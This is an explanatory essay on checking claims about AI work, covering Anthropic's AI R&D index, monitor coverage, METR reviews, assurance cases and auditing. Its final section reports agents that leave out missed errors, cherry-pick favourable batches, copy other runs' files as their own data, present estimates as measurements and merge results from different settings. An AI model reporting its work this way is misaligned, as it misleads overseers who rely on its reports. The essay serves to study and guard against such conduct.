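Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduces an index of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. According to the index, Claude "leads" 26% of this work. This percentage concerns an AI system's work rather than its self-knowledge, but it raises similar problems.

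The scale behind the figure comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. "Leads" means AL4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic built the index by using its own models to rate its work from internal records, including Slack messages. It reported 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February.

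Outsiders can read the definition of the levels and apply it to other work, but they can't see which tasks Anthropic counted or how much weight each received. Without the internal records, they can't rate the same tasks again. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work.

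Small errors in the ratings could change the figure considerably. Anthropic puts more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above. (At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction.) Suppose the true share at these levels is 90%, none of it is at AL5, and the rating model mistakes one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4 but makes no other errors. If x is the true share at AL4, then

x + 0.1 × (0.9 − x) = 0.26, so x ≈ 0.19

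Claude would then lead 19% of the work, not 26%. The low figure for February doesn't rule out such errors, because there may have been few AL3 tasks to misclassify that month. An evaluator with access could measure the errors by having people rate a random sample. With 300 equally weighted tasks, she could estimate the share at AL4 to within about five percentage points.

Anthropic also published a figure for how many of its research agents' actions it monitors. Mint reports that 100% of them pass through an automatic monitor before they take effect. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. The 100% is the share of actions the monitor screens, much like the 99% of decisions in the agent's log, and the share of harmful actions it stops could be far lower.

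Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor figures of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of what such access can achieve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

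People with access to the same records can still disagree about what they show. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

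Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways have long had to persuade a regulator that a system is safe before operating it. They often do this with an assurance case, a structured document that connects a main claim to evidence (usually called a safety case when the claim is about safety). The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test, supports each with evidence, and argues that together they establish the main claim.

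An assurance case for "the agent flagged 80 of its 400 errors" might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The audit found almost all the errors | A second auditor checked a random sample of decisions | The second auditor found many new errors |
| The agent raised its flags before it saw the audit | The auditor stored a dated copy of the flags | The agent could have changed the copy |
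| The auditor matched flags to errors correctly | Another person matched them again | The two people often disagreed |

The argument is that the count can be wrong only if the list of errors, the list of flags or the matching between them is wrong. A critic can challenge this argument as well as the evidence, for example by pointing out that both auditors used the same outdated price list and so missed the same errors.

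The form also shows how quickly uncertainty grows. If each of the three smaller claims has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is about 86%. With ten such claims, it would be about 60%. To be 99% sure of a conclusion that depends on all ten, one would need to be about 99.9% sure of each.

A well-organised assurance case can still be badly wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that led to the fire. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe, so they treated the document as a formality instead of a search for hazards.

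In 2020, Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors proposed ways to make claims about AI development easier to verify. They called a claim verifiable if it could turn out to be false and people can use evidence and arguments to support or attack it. Under their proposals, developers of important systems would keep audit trails of how they built and operated them, and would measure precisely how much computing power their projects used. Independent auditors would examine developers' claims, and outsiders could earn rewards for finding safety problems or biases. Universities would receive more computing power, partly so that they could test companies' claims.

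These proposals mostly concern organisations' claims, but the same reasoning applies to an agent's claims about itself. An agent can cite an audit trail as evidence, and a reward for finding faults gives others a reason to look for what the agent left out.

### Omitted, selected and invented records

Evidence links let a reader check whether the items in a report have support, but not whether the report left anything out. An agent that correctly flagged 80 errors and missed 320 could submit only the 80, with perfect evidence for each. Every claim would pass, and the reader would not learn about the other 320. To find those, an auditor has to sample at random from a complete list that the agent does not control.

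An agent can also choose which true records to present. Suppose it has a 20% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, and its 400 errors fall into 40 batches of ten. It then has about a 74% chance of noticing at least half the errors in at least one batch. It could cite that batch and claim 50% coverage, and anyone who checked the batch would find the count correct. The reader can prevent this by choosing the batch herself, or by requiring the agent to name it before anyone knows the result.

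Some records do not come from the work they appear to document. The word counts in OpenAI's example looked like measurements, but the model had decided to estimate instead of counting. During an early trial of ResearchGym, an agent could not generate some data it needed, so it searched the disk and copied files from earlier runs. Those files came from real calculations, which other agents had done. Garikaparthi and colleagues then isolated the agents from one another's files and had another AI agent inspect the logs and file changes after each run for signs of cheating. This inspection depends on accurate logs, so agents should not be able to edit them.

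Even a complete and genuine record may not support the claim that an agent bases on it. One agent in ResearchGym had to improve a system that matches pictures with captions in both directions. With one setting, the system found the right caption for 79.0% of pictures but the right picture for only 0.1% of captions. With another setting, those figures were 0.1% and 79.26%. The agent reported 79.0% and 79.26% as the results of a single method. Both figures were correct, so a reader who traced each to its source would have discovered the problem only by checking whether the same setting had produced them.
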